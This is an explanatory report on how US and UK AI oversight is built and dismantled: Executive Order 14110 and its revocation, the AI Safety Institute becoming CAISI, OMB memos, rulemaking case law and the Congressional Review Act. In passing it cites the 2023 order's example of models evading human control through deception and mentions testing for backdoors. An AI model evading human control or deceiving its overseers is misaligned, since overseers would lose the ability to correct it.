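# Why AI Oversight Is Faster to Dismantle Than to Rebuild, and Whether That Favours Deregulation

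## AI oversight bodies and what it means to undo them

AI oversight is the work that governments do to examine, test or constrain artificial intelligence systems. The public bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, date from 2023 or later, and their short history already shows that oversight can be undone faster than it is built. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main US federal policy on AI safety. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, hours after taking the oath, along with dozens of other Biden orders, as AEI's *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) recounted with approval. Britain began assembling what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Nearly three years later it had roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), making it one of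 the largest such efforts anywhere.

If a new government can end in a morning the oversight that took its predecessor years to set up, then alternating between parties that want more oversight and parties that want less may not be neutral. It might push policy steadily toward deregulation, only keep the average level of oversight low, or fix certain values in place because both sides happen to keep them. Evidence for one of these outcomes is often not evidence for the others.

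### What an oversight institution does

An oversight institution is a public body or standing legal duty that a government uses to examine, test or constrain AI systems. Oversight consists of testing, reporting duties, standards and enforcement, and few institutions cover all four.

Testing means running a model through tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard. The AI Security Institute spent its first year building evaluation suites, which are sets of tests that staff can repeat as models grow more powerful. Staff report their findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the problem. The Star reported that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. The UK government justified the expense by arguing that officials must understand the technology before they can regulate it, and that they need their own expertise to do so.

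A reporting duty obliges companies to tell the government things it could not otherwise learn. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share details of how those systems worked before releasing them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described this requirement as still in effect until the day the order was revoked. Standards are agreed methods for measuring a system or making it secure. Enforcement is the power to make someone stop. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI in medical devices, can recall products under statute. Partly for that reason, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates it as strong on corrigibility, roughly the capacity to correct mistakes.

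The federal AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department does a good deal of testing but no enforcement. It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name reflects a September 2026 order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It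 lists no power to demand a model or block a release. Dismantling such a body would therefore sacrifice tests, knowledge and working relationships without lifting any prohibition.

### The instruments that create one

An executive order is a written direction from the president to the executive branch. The president can issue or revoke one without a vote in Congress.

Agency guidance turns broad directions into instructions that officials can follow. The example that matters most here comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for the internal running of government. OMB issued a memorandum on federal use of AI in March 2024 and, under Trump, a replacement in April 2025. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call such documents "intermediate instruments", because they sit between the principles in an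 order and the daily practice of agencies. They bind: under both versions, an agency whose high-impact AI falls short of a set of minimum practices must stop using it. (Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working in the Biden White House, so this is partly an insider's account.)

A regulation applies to people outside government, such as companies. An agency issues it under a power granted by statute, normally after publishing a draft and inviting comment, which takes time. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers to report their training plans and safety test results. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, published by an advocacy group, notes that the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. So the reporting duty may have been in force under the order, as The Philadelphia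 Inquirer described it, but the regulation meant to establish it was still a draft.

A statute is a law that the legislature passes, and a president cannot repeal it alone. Two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, directed OMB to write guidance on AI before Biden's order did. An appropriation is a law that grants money, often for a single year, and is separate from the law that gives a body its powers. A voluntary agreement is a promise of cooperation that no law requires a company to make. The Biden administration negotiated voluntary safety commitments with sixteen leading AI companies.

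The Commerce Department announced the US centre a day after Biden's order but set it up inside NIST under powers the department had long held. The centre therefore did not depend on the order and survived its repeal, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted at the time. Brookings made the wider point that the repeal nullified the order but did not address the actions agencies had already taken under it.

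### Three claims that run together

The speed claim is that governments can end oversight much faster than they can build it, a gap that can be called reversal asymmetry. Its main scholarly support comes from work on government agencies in general. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) distinguish the repeal of particular rules from the erosion of an agency's staff, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation. Repeal typically has to follow public procedures that courts can review, and they think an incoming administration can reverse it fairly easily. Erosion happens largely out of view, and repairing it takes time the next president could have spent governing. Their examples include Nixon, Reagan and Trump's first term, and they warn that a president of any party could use the same methods.

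Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, applied much the same reasoning to AI after a reported plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. These are recent hires, whom the government can fire more easily than other staff. Frazier expected a long-term loss of expertise and contrasted the plan with the slow pace of federal hiring. By October 2024, a White House drive for AI talent had brought in 250 people across the whole government. The two numbers are not fully comparable, since many of the 497 did not work on AI, but the concern about replacing specialists does not depend on the exact count.

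An analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the revocation but thought it would be difficult to deal with much of what the Biden team had left behind in the agencies. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI policy in US states that also looks at federal, European and Canadian cases, partly supports this view. It found that durability varied with the instrument. Federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI systems since December 2020, under three administrations. Protections for individuals that rested on executive guidance were "fast and revocable", while those in statutes were slow to arrive but lasted. The claim that oversight is faster to dismantle than to rebuild therefore seems to hold for only some instruments.

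The ratchet claim adds that, because teardown is faster, each swing between governments leaves policy lastingly closer to deregulation, so the next swing starts further along. Nobody appears to have published this argument about AI oversight under alternating governments. It is a reconstruction that joins the speed claim to an old metaphor, which has usually described movement in the opposite direction. The economic historian Robert Higgs used it for the growth of the state, arguing that wars and emergencies enlarge government powers, which then recede only partially. In 1970s Britain, the Conservative politician Keith Joseph complained that his party had chased a middle ground that socialism kept moving leftward. Neither argument relies on speed, since Higgs's depends on powers remaining after the crisis and Joseph's depends on an opposition that moves its own starting point.

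A ratchet requires some of the loss from each teardown to carry over into the next cycle, and the ratchet claim does not yet show that this happens. If each government that favours oversight can start rebuilding from the same place, quick teardown means fewer years of working oversight per cycle, and so a lower average, but the second cycle looks just like the first. This is a pendulum, with no lasting change in either direction. Freeman and Jacobs suggest one way the loss could carry over when they remark that deregulatory tools, once a president has used them, tend to stay in use.

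The closest published argument about one-way change in AI is Barnett (2026), *The Closing Window*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rates each pathway by how easily they could reverse it. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible and societal dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. He rates two pathways as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, which lowers the computing power needed for a given ability, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Most of the pathways that are hard to reverse are technological and have little to do with changes of government. But the argument makes the prospect of restoring oversight later less reassuring. If a dangerous model spreads while oversight is weak, a later government could restore every law and office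 and still be unable to recall the model.

In the case of the US centre, the speed claim holds but the ratchet claim fails. Commerce took nearly a year after Biden's order just to propose its reporting rule, and Trump's first-day actions froze that rule at once. But federal testing did not keep shrinking. The centre leads a taskforce on the national security risks of AI models, which started with experts from six named departments and agencies; NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* puts participation at more than ten by May 2026. That month the centre also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The White House was by then weighing a formal government review of new models before release, according to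 The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot*. All of this happened under Trump, who had revoked Biden's order. One episode cannot rule out a ratchet over several decades, but it shows that dismantling oversight quickly does not always start one.

The entrenchment claim, which is about content more than quantity, holds that repeated swings fix some value commitments in place. A value commitment is a judgement, written into policy, about what AI systems or their makers should protect or promote, such as civil rights, national security or political neutrality. The reasoning would be that a provision which survives a hostile government is no longer associated with one party, so later governments have less reason to attack it. This claim too is partly a reconstruction. Friedler and Selbst (2025) come closest to holding it in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, which identifies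 five features that the Biden and Trump memos share, including minimum safeguards for high-impact systems and public inventories of AI use. However, they do not credit the swings, and instead explain that a large government needs documents like these to function.

The loss of individual notice shows how the speed claim can hold while entrenchment fails. Friedler and Selbst trace the 2024 memo to a decade of advocacy and research on civil rights harms from AI. The memo required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to keep ways of opting out. On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered a revision within sixty days. The replacement appeared ten weeks after the order and dropped both protections. It kept the inventories, but entrenchment may not be the reason, since the 2022 statute requires them regardless of what either party believes about them.

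### Four things a government can undo separately

An AI oversight body depends on legal authority, money, staff and expertise, and the cooperation of companies. A government can take away any of the four and leave the rest in place, so much of the confusion about speed comes from treating an institution as either there or gone. This breakdown builds on Freeman and Jacobs's list of agency capacities. Company cooperation is less prominent in general accounts of agencies, but a testing body that cannot compel anyone has little to test without it.

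A signature can end legal authority, as it did for the reporting duty in Biden's order. An oversight body can also lose its funding while keeping its authority. Nixon refused to spend funds that Congress had appropriated, a practice known as impoundment. Congress passed a law against it in 1974, but Freeman and Jacobs judge the law to be an ineffective barrier. An AI institute whose funds were impounded would keep its mandate but be unable to pay for the computers its tests run on.

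Staffing was nearly the weak point of the US AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, the institute's authority was intact, but Fortune (2025) reported that neither it nor NIST had permanent leadership: NIST's director had left at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the institute, had just announced her departure. Virtually all of the institute's employees were probationary. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* called their possible dismissal an existential threat to the institute, but said the threat had not materialised.

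Companies can choose to stop cooperating, and after the revocation Americans for Responsible Innovation thought it unclear whether they would keep their voluntary commitments. But many companies had wanted the institute, and Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir had joined a coalition of more than 45 organisations asking Congress to establish it in law. When its direction changed, the centre renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, and cooperation continued on the new terms.

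A government may also keep all four and change their purpose, which political scientists call conversion. When the Commerce secretary renamed the institute in June 2025, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of its core mission in a statement that MacKenzie published. The testing did continue, but the centre's duties now also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is unusual work for a safety institute. Whether this change undoes oversight depends on whether one judges oversight by the amount of testing or by its purpose.

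Separating the four also makes the contrast between Washington and London less striking. It sets the legal force of an American order, which a president can create or revoke with a signature, against the staff of a British laboratory, which any government would be slow to assemble. A fair comparison would look at legal authority in both countries, or at staff in both. In early 2025 the United States lost some leaders and faced the threat of a much larger loss of staff, so its experience is weaker evidence of how fast a government can dismantle a working laboratory than the one-day revocation might suggest.

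## How the United States revoked its 2023 AI order and what remained

Executive Order 14110 was in force for 448 days, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked it with a single line in a longer order. How much oversight this removed depends on what Biden's order had required and of whom, and on how much of the work agencies had already done.

### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register, mostly instructions to federal agencies with deadlines. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for financial institutions on AI and cybersecurity. The Department of Homeland Security had to set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

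Section 4.2 contained the main duty on companies. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct and survey industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require, within 90 days, reports from any company developing or planning a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, by finding and exploiting software flaws, or by evading human control through deception. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they protected both from attackers. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

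Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run slower, but the government would still have known about most of those capable of such a training run before anyone started one.

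Section 4.2 gave the government no power to block a training run or a release. A company with alarming test results had to disclose them but could then sell the model.

Biden also instructed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. He used economic emergency powers, based on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.

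### How much agencies had finished

On the order's first anniversary, The White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed every action due that year on schedule, "more than one hundred in all". *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, a record kept by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 150 separate requirements in the order. It could confirm 11 of the 21 requirements that were due within 90 days and that the White House claimed as complete. At 180 days it could confirm 49 of 69.

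The shortfall is weak evidence that agencies had missed their deadlines, because the Stanford team relied on public information and some agencies published very little. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined a smaller sample. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* covered 13 management and hiring requirements due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

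There seems to be no independent count of how many requirements agencies had completed by the day the order was revoked. Stanford HAI last updated the status of each requirement in June 2024 and closed its tracker after Trump rescinded the order. The best available comparison is between the government's own count of over a hundred completed tasks and Stanford's total of roughly 150, and the two may have divided up the tasks differently.

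### The revocation and the review

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on 20 January, revoked 78 orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order was 59th on the list, between one on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The preamble attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

The administration gave its reasons concerning AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and said AI systems had to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). An accompanying fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), called Biden's order "dangerous" and said it imposed "onerous and unnecessary government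 control" that would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's technological lead. It also credited the new order with the revocation, which had already happened. The fact sheet listed the first Trump administration's AI measures, starting with a 2019 executive order, so the administration was presenting the change as a return to an earlier policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation recorded a narrower legal complaint from some Republicans in Congress, who thought the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting this kind of information.

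Agencies' actions under the 2023 order remained in effect after its revocation, so Executive Order 14179 directed three White House officials, responsible for science, AI and national security, to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under it. Where the officials found a conflict with the new policy, agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose doing so. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant every exemption the law allowed until they could. These exemptions could speed up the dismantling of oversight, because an agency could stop applying a rule well before formally repealing it.

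Trump set no deadline for the review, but he gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The plan appeared in July 2025, and the law firm Paul Hastings counted over 90 federal policy actions in it.

### What ended and what remained

The companies' reporting duty ended on the first day. The White House had stated in October 2024 that developers had already reported their red-team results, training plans and computing clusters to Commerce. Commerce collected this information while its reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was still a draft. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the draft would have required developers to report every quarter on their plans for the following six months. The freeze that stopped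 the draft also stopped the rule for cloud providers, which Commerce had proposed in January 2024 and never made final.

Finished work was much harder to undo. NIST had published guidance on the risks of generative AI, and the Treasury had released a report on managing AI risks in finance. The Department of Energy had built and used tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected such one-off products to survive unless the new administration objected to a particular one. Even if a government stops recommending a document, people who have copies can go on using it.

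Two rules from the Department of Health and Human Services also had legal force. One was on the transparency of algorithms in certified health software. The other, issued under the Affordable Care Act, requires health providers to look for and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use. The White House had listed both among the order's achievements, but revoking the order did not repeal them because they were final regulations.

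Some of what the order had produced remained useful for a time. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which gave researchers access to computing power and data, had supported more than 150 teams by October 2024. The order that created it was gone, but the pilot was scheduled to run until January 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that existing projects would continue but new ones might not start. Commerce presumably kept the reports that companies had already filed, but a description of a training run planned for 2024 soon loses its value when developers release new models every few months.

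Other measures survived because Trump chose to keep them. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, noted the next day that the list of revocations omitted Biden's January 2025 order on energy and data centres, and suggested that Trump's wish to see the industry grow might explain the omission. In March, Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House, as the law on emergencies required. His letter, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirmed that the 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, on which the cloud-provider proposal relied, remained in effect. As long as it continues, a later president who wanted that rule would not have to declare a new emergency.

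### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The AI Safety Institute outlived the order because separate Commerce powers made it legally independent, but the two were still close politically. In 2024 the department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the institute as established "at the direction of President Biden". Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 also served as the institute's formal charter. That memorandum was not among the 78 revoked actions, but Trump's first-day order put all national security memorandums from Biden's term under review, with recommendations due in 45 days.

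Because the institute rested on separate authority, it did not close automatically. But a Commerce secretary could have used the same authority to shut it or give it other work, so this does not explain why the new administration kept it. In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the institute to continue under a new name, mainly because so many companies and legislators from both parties supported it.

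The AI Safety Institute then spent several months without clear direction, short of leaders and with its staff under threat. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) credited Kelly, who left in February after a year as director, with the agreements that let the institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. A few days later, Axios (2025) reported that Trump had not nominated a permanent head of NIST.

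Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd because the body had no power to regulate anyone. The department announced no job cuts with the new name.

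Under the duties listed with the statement, the centre kept its voluntary agreements and security testing. It was also to assess the abilities of adversaries' AI, look for backdoors and foreign influence in it, and track international competition. The centre was also told to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Biden's order had named the evasion of human control as one of its three examples of danger. Lutnick did not include it in his examples of demonstrable risks, although the wording left room for others.

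MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece a month later, took the new name as a sign of a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The two lists of duties support Carvao on the institute's aims and MacKenzie on its day-to-day testing. Staff who could already test whether a model would help with bioweapons could keep doing so under either name.

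The record on funding is mixed. For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration proposed $831.9 million for NIST, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025). Congress rejected the cut, and in January 2026 legislators agreed on $1.85 billion, including at least $55 million for AI. Federal Budget IQ quoted the explanatory statement as directing "up to" $10 million to the centre, which sets a maximum but no minimum. A coalition of 26 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) nonetheless treated the $10 million as allocated when it wrote to the House in April to ask for more.

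The large total for NIST is also a little misleading. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that about $663 million of it went to projects that members of Congress had picked themselves. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857 million to $844 million.

The administration proposed raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, while cutting NIST as a whole by 28 percent, not counting projects chosen by Congress. It had revoked Biden's order in its first hours, yet within eighteen months it was seeking more money for the testing body that Biden's Commerce Department had founded. Part of the stated purpose was to promote American AI abroad and achieve "dominance over foreign competitors", so not all of the increase would pay for oversight. Congress had not passed the 2027 budget when Gates and Szakal gave their figures in June 2026.

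The centre's leadership remained its least stable part. In April 2026 the administration picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, and dropped him almost at once. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a legal fight with the administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Commerce gave a milder account in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026), saying it had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Its choice, former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People who know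 how to evaluate frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. If a past employer can disqualify a candidate, the centre has fewer qualified people to choose from, a loss that would not show up in its budget or list of duties.

### Did revocation change much?

Some observers thought that revoking the order would make little practical difference. Axios (2024) predicted before the election that most of it would be in effect before any new administration took office. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the outlet that it would make no sense for the winner to discard the agencies' work and start again. After the revocation, his organisation called the immediate impact "limited". On this view, the order had imposed few binding duties on anyone outside government, so revoking it removed few obligations.

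The inventory supports much of this. Only one substantial duty on AI developers was in effect on 20 January, a reporting requirement. Most of the rest was documents that agencies had already published, and the testing institute kept operating. The administration's description of the order as onerous government control is hard to reconcile with a single substantial duty on developers.

But the reporting duty mattered more than the argument implies. In October 2024 the institute had voluntary testing agreements with two developers, while the duty required every company above the threshold to report. Once the duty ended, the government depended on what companies chose to share, and companies with something to hide have the least reason to share it.

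It also counts only the duties in force on the day of the revocation, and some of the order's voluntary measures were meant to become compulsory. Biden had told officials to turn safety guidelines for critical infrastructure into requirements, "through regulatory or other appropriate action", within 240 days of their completion. If the guidelines came out on schedule, that work was due in late December 2024, about four weeks before the order was revoked. The White House's anniversary list mentions the guidelines but no mandate. The quarterly reporting rule was at a similar stage. Much of what companies escaped was therefore regulation that had not yet taken effect.

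Some of the completed tasks also required continuing work. Agencies had to reassess AI risks to critical infrastructure at least once a year, and Commerce had to keep updating the reporting thresholds as technology changed. A tracker can mark the first assessment as done, but that assessment is of little use for judging the risks of systems that companies build two years later.

The reporting duty could probably be rebuilt faster than it first appears. Biden's order gave Commerce 90 days to impose it, and revoking the order left the Defense Production Act, which supplied the legal power, unchanged. If Congress keeps that power in force, a later president could use it again and probably have reports coming in within months. That government could also ask companies about models they had already released, but it could not recover the advance warning it had missed.

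## How law makes some AI rules easier to undo than others

A government usually needs a legal instrument of the same rank or higher to undo an existing one. Trump could therefore revoke Biden's executive order on AI by signing another, but the two health regulations that agencies had finished under Biden's order stayed in force. The table compares the steps for creating and undoing the five instruments that US oversight of AI has mostly relied on. The times are approximate, and those for White House guidance come from the two OMB memos on AI.

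| Instrument | To create it | Time | To undo it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Staff draft it, agencies comment, the president signs | Weeks to months | The president signs another order | A day |
| White House guidance | OMB drafts a memo, consults agencies and issues it | About five months (2024 memo) | OMB issues a replacement | About ten weeks (2025 memo) |
| Final regulation | An agency with power under a statute publishes a draft, takes comments, answers them and gives reasons | One year to several | The same steps, or a vote of Congress under the Congressional Review Act | One year to several, or a few months by vote |
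| Statute | Both chambers pass it, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president signs | Often years | The same steps | Often years |
| Appropriation | Both chambers pass it and the president signs | Months, usually every year | Congress declines to renew it | It lapses when its term ends |

Repealing a regulation or statute ordinarily takes as long as adopting one. The difference in time is greatest for executive orders, but much of it comes from the work that follows signing. Biden's order gave agencies more than a hundred tasks, whereas a revocation takes effect without further work.

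### Which executive orders presidents revoke

Officials across the executive branch negotiate over the text of an executive order in a "central clearance" process that OMB manages, according to a Cato Institute review of Andrew Rudalevige's book *By Executive Order*. A list of revocations leaves less to negotiate, and a president-elect's staff can write one before the inauguration. Presidents of both parties make use of this. Soon after taking office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. In 2025, by contrast, Trump signed 78 revocations in one day.

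Even so, most orders last. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, by the political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017), examines revocations between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis to estimate how an order's traits affect the risk that a president will revoke it while it is still in force. The main figures here come from Knowt's study notes on the article, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*. Presidents revoked 25 percent of the orders. The risk was 20 percent lower for orders issued under divided government, when the president's party did not control all of Congress, and 30 percent lower for orders that relied on recent statutes. Foreign policy orders had a 24 percent lower risk than domestic ones. The risk rose when a president of the other party took office.

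Thrower explains the first result by arguing that a president facing a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which successors have less reason to attack. But Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once in 1986, nearly a quarter of all the revocations in the data. His White House called them obsolete or inactive, so they are weak evidence about political reversals, and the main effects weaken when they are excluded.

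Some traits of Biden's AI order made it less likely to be undone, and others made it more likely. He signed it while Republicans controlled the House, which on these estimates lowered the risk, and its main duty rested on a statute, although one from 1950. But his successor came from the other party. None of the results compares orders that add regulation with orders that remove it, so they give no evidence that oversight orders are undone sooner than others.

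White House guidance is almost as easy to undo, since OMB can replace its own memos without Congress's approval. A new memo can keep parts of the old one, though. Gaikwad and colleagues note that the 2025 memo kept the 2024 requirements for human oversight and a route of appeal, even though it dropped other parts.

### Why repealing a regulation takes as long as making one

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act, defines rulemaking to include amending and repealing a rule. To repeal a regulation, an agency therefore normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to the serious ones and give reasons that a court can review.

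In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency's reasons for rescinding a rule must pass the same test as its reasons for issuing one. The Transportation Department had ordered carmakers in 1977 to start fitting new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts. Its road safety agency rescinded the requirement in 1981, after Reagan took office, reasoning that most carmakers would choose detachable belts and that many drivers would detach them. Insurers sued. The carmakers argued that courts should review a rescission as leniently as a decision not to regulate in the first place. The Court disagreed, and all the justices found that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The department issued a new version of the requirement in 1984.

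*FCC v. Fox* (2009) concerned a change towards stricter regulation. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could be indecent. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the agency had explained the change well enough. An agency must admit that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old. It must explain more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old policy.

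Under the two cases, an agency must meet the same test to repeal a rule as to adopt one. If the Department of Health and Human Services wanted to repeal its rule on discrimination in medical decision tools, it would have to explain what had changed since it adopted the rule. This requirement protects only finished rules, so the Commerce Department did not have to explain in detail why it left its draft reporting rule unfinished.

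An agency can also leave a rule in place and stop enforcing it. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review a decision not to enforce. That makes non-enforcement quick, but the next administration can resume enforcement just as quickly if the agency still has the staff.

### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 gave Congress a faster way to remove regulations. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which has 60 legislative days to act on a resolution of disapproval. The Senate can pass one by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. If the president signs the resolution, the rule is void, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute specifically authorises it.

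If Congress adjourns before the 60 days are up, the count starts again in the next session. A new Congress can therefore overturn rules from the last months of the previous administration. For the Congress that convened in January 2025, this window reached back to 16 August 2024. According to American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, the act has mattered mainly after changes of government because presidents rarely approve the repeal of their own administration's rules, so repeal usually requires a new president whose party also controls both chambers.

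Congress used the Congressional Review Act to repeal just one rule in the act's first 20 years, a Clinton administration rule on workplace injuries. It repealed 16 rules in Trump's first term, three in 2021 under Biden and 22 in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Ballotpedia (2025) put the total at 42 repeals, 38 of them signed by Trump. Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules over roughly the same period, according to an estimate in Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*, so Congress has used the act to repeal fewer than one in 2,000.

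Republican presidents signed 39 of the 42, and most of those resolutions removed regulation, but nothing in the act favours deregulation. A rule that repeals another rule is itself a rule, so Congress can disapprove it. One of the three resolutions that Biden signed restored limits on methane from oil and gas operations by striking down a Trump rule that had loosened them. Members of Congress have tried the same since. The White House's *Statements of Administration Policy* lists resolutions from May 2026 against the withdrawal of consumer finance guidance. Newsroom America's *Senate Floor Today* (2026) reported that the Senate's schedule on 3 December included one against a rule that rescinds part of the protection for endangered species.

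Differences in opportunity explain only a little of the imbalance. Republicans took over the presidency with control of both chambers in 2001, 2017 and 2025, and Democrats did so in 2009 and 2021, but Obama signed no resolutions. The bar on similar rules probably explains more. If a party repeals a weak rule by resolution, a court might later find a stronger rule on the same subject too similar, which is a risk for a party that wants strong regulation but not for one that wants no rule.

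The imbalance will probably continue for now. Democrats will control Congress after the 2026 midterms, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) suggests that the act may play a different role. Democrats could pass resolutions against Trump's rules, but he could veto them. Biden vetoed 11 resolutions in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

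Congress repealed 22 rules under the Congressional Review Act in 2025. None concerned AI, and 18 were environmental. But Commerce's AI reporting rule could have been repealed the same way. The department proposed it in September 2024, so a final version would have fallen within the act's review window, and Congress could have voided it within months and barred a similar one. Because the rule never became final, a later government can still issue it. The Regulatory Review found that five of the repealed rules existed only because advocacy groups had won court deadlines that forced agencies to finish them late in Biden's term. Their repeal also limited the agencies' freedom to write new ones.

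A careful administration can avoid most of this. The same analysis points out that Biden's officials finished their main priorities before the window opened. Of more than 100 major rules issued inside it and free of court deadlines, Congress repealed two. (One of its authors, Richard Revesz, ran the White House office that managed this timing, so he is partly grading his own work.)

The act's reach has also grown. Nine of the 22 resolutions targeted decisions that the agencies had never treated as rules, including permissions for California to set its own vehicle standards and management plans for public land. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's adviser on procedure both said the California permissions were not rules, but the Senate went ahead anyway. In 2026 Congress used the act against a three-year-old order that kept mining out of national forest land in Minnesota. Congress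 Docket lists the resolution as introduced on 12 January and signed on 27 April, 105 days later, and LegiList records a Senate vote of 50 to 49.

People disagree about how far this loophole will extend. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) quotes James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, who expects it to keep growing until it works like ordinary lawmaking, and Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who thinks such cases will be very rare. If Goodwin is right, AI guidance that agencies never sent to Congress could become a target years later. The act exempts rules about agency management, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *A Lookback at the Law* explains, so OMB's memos on how agencies use AI might be protected.

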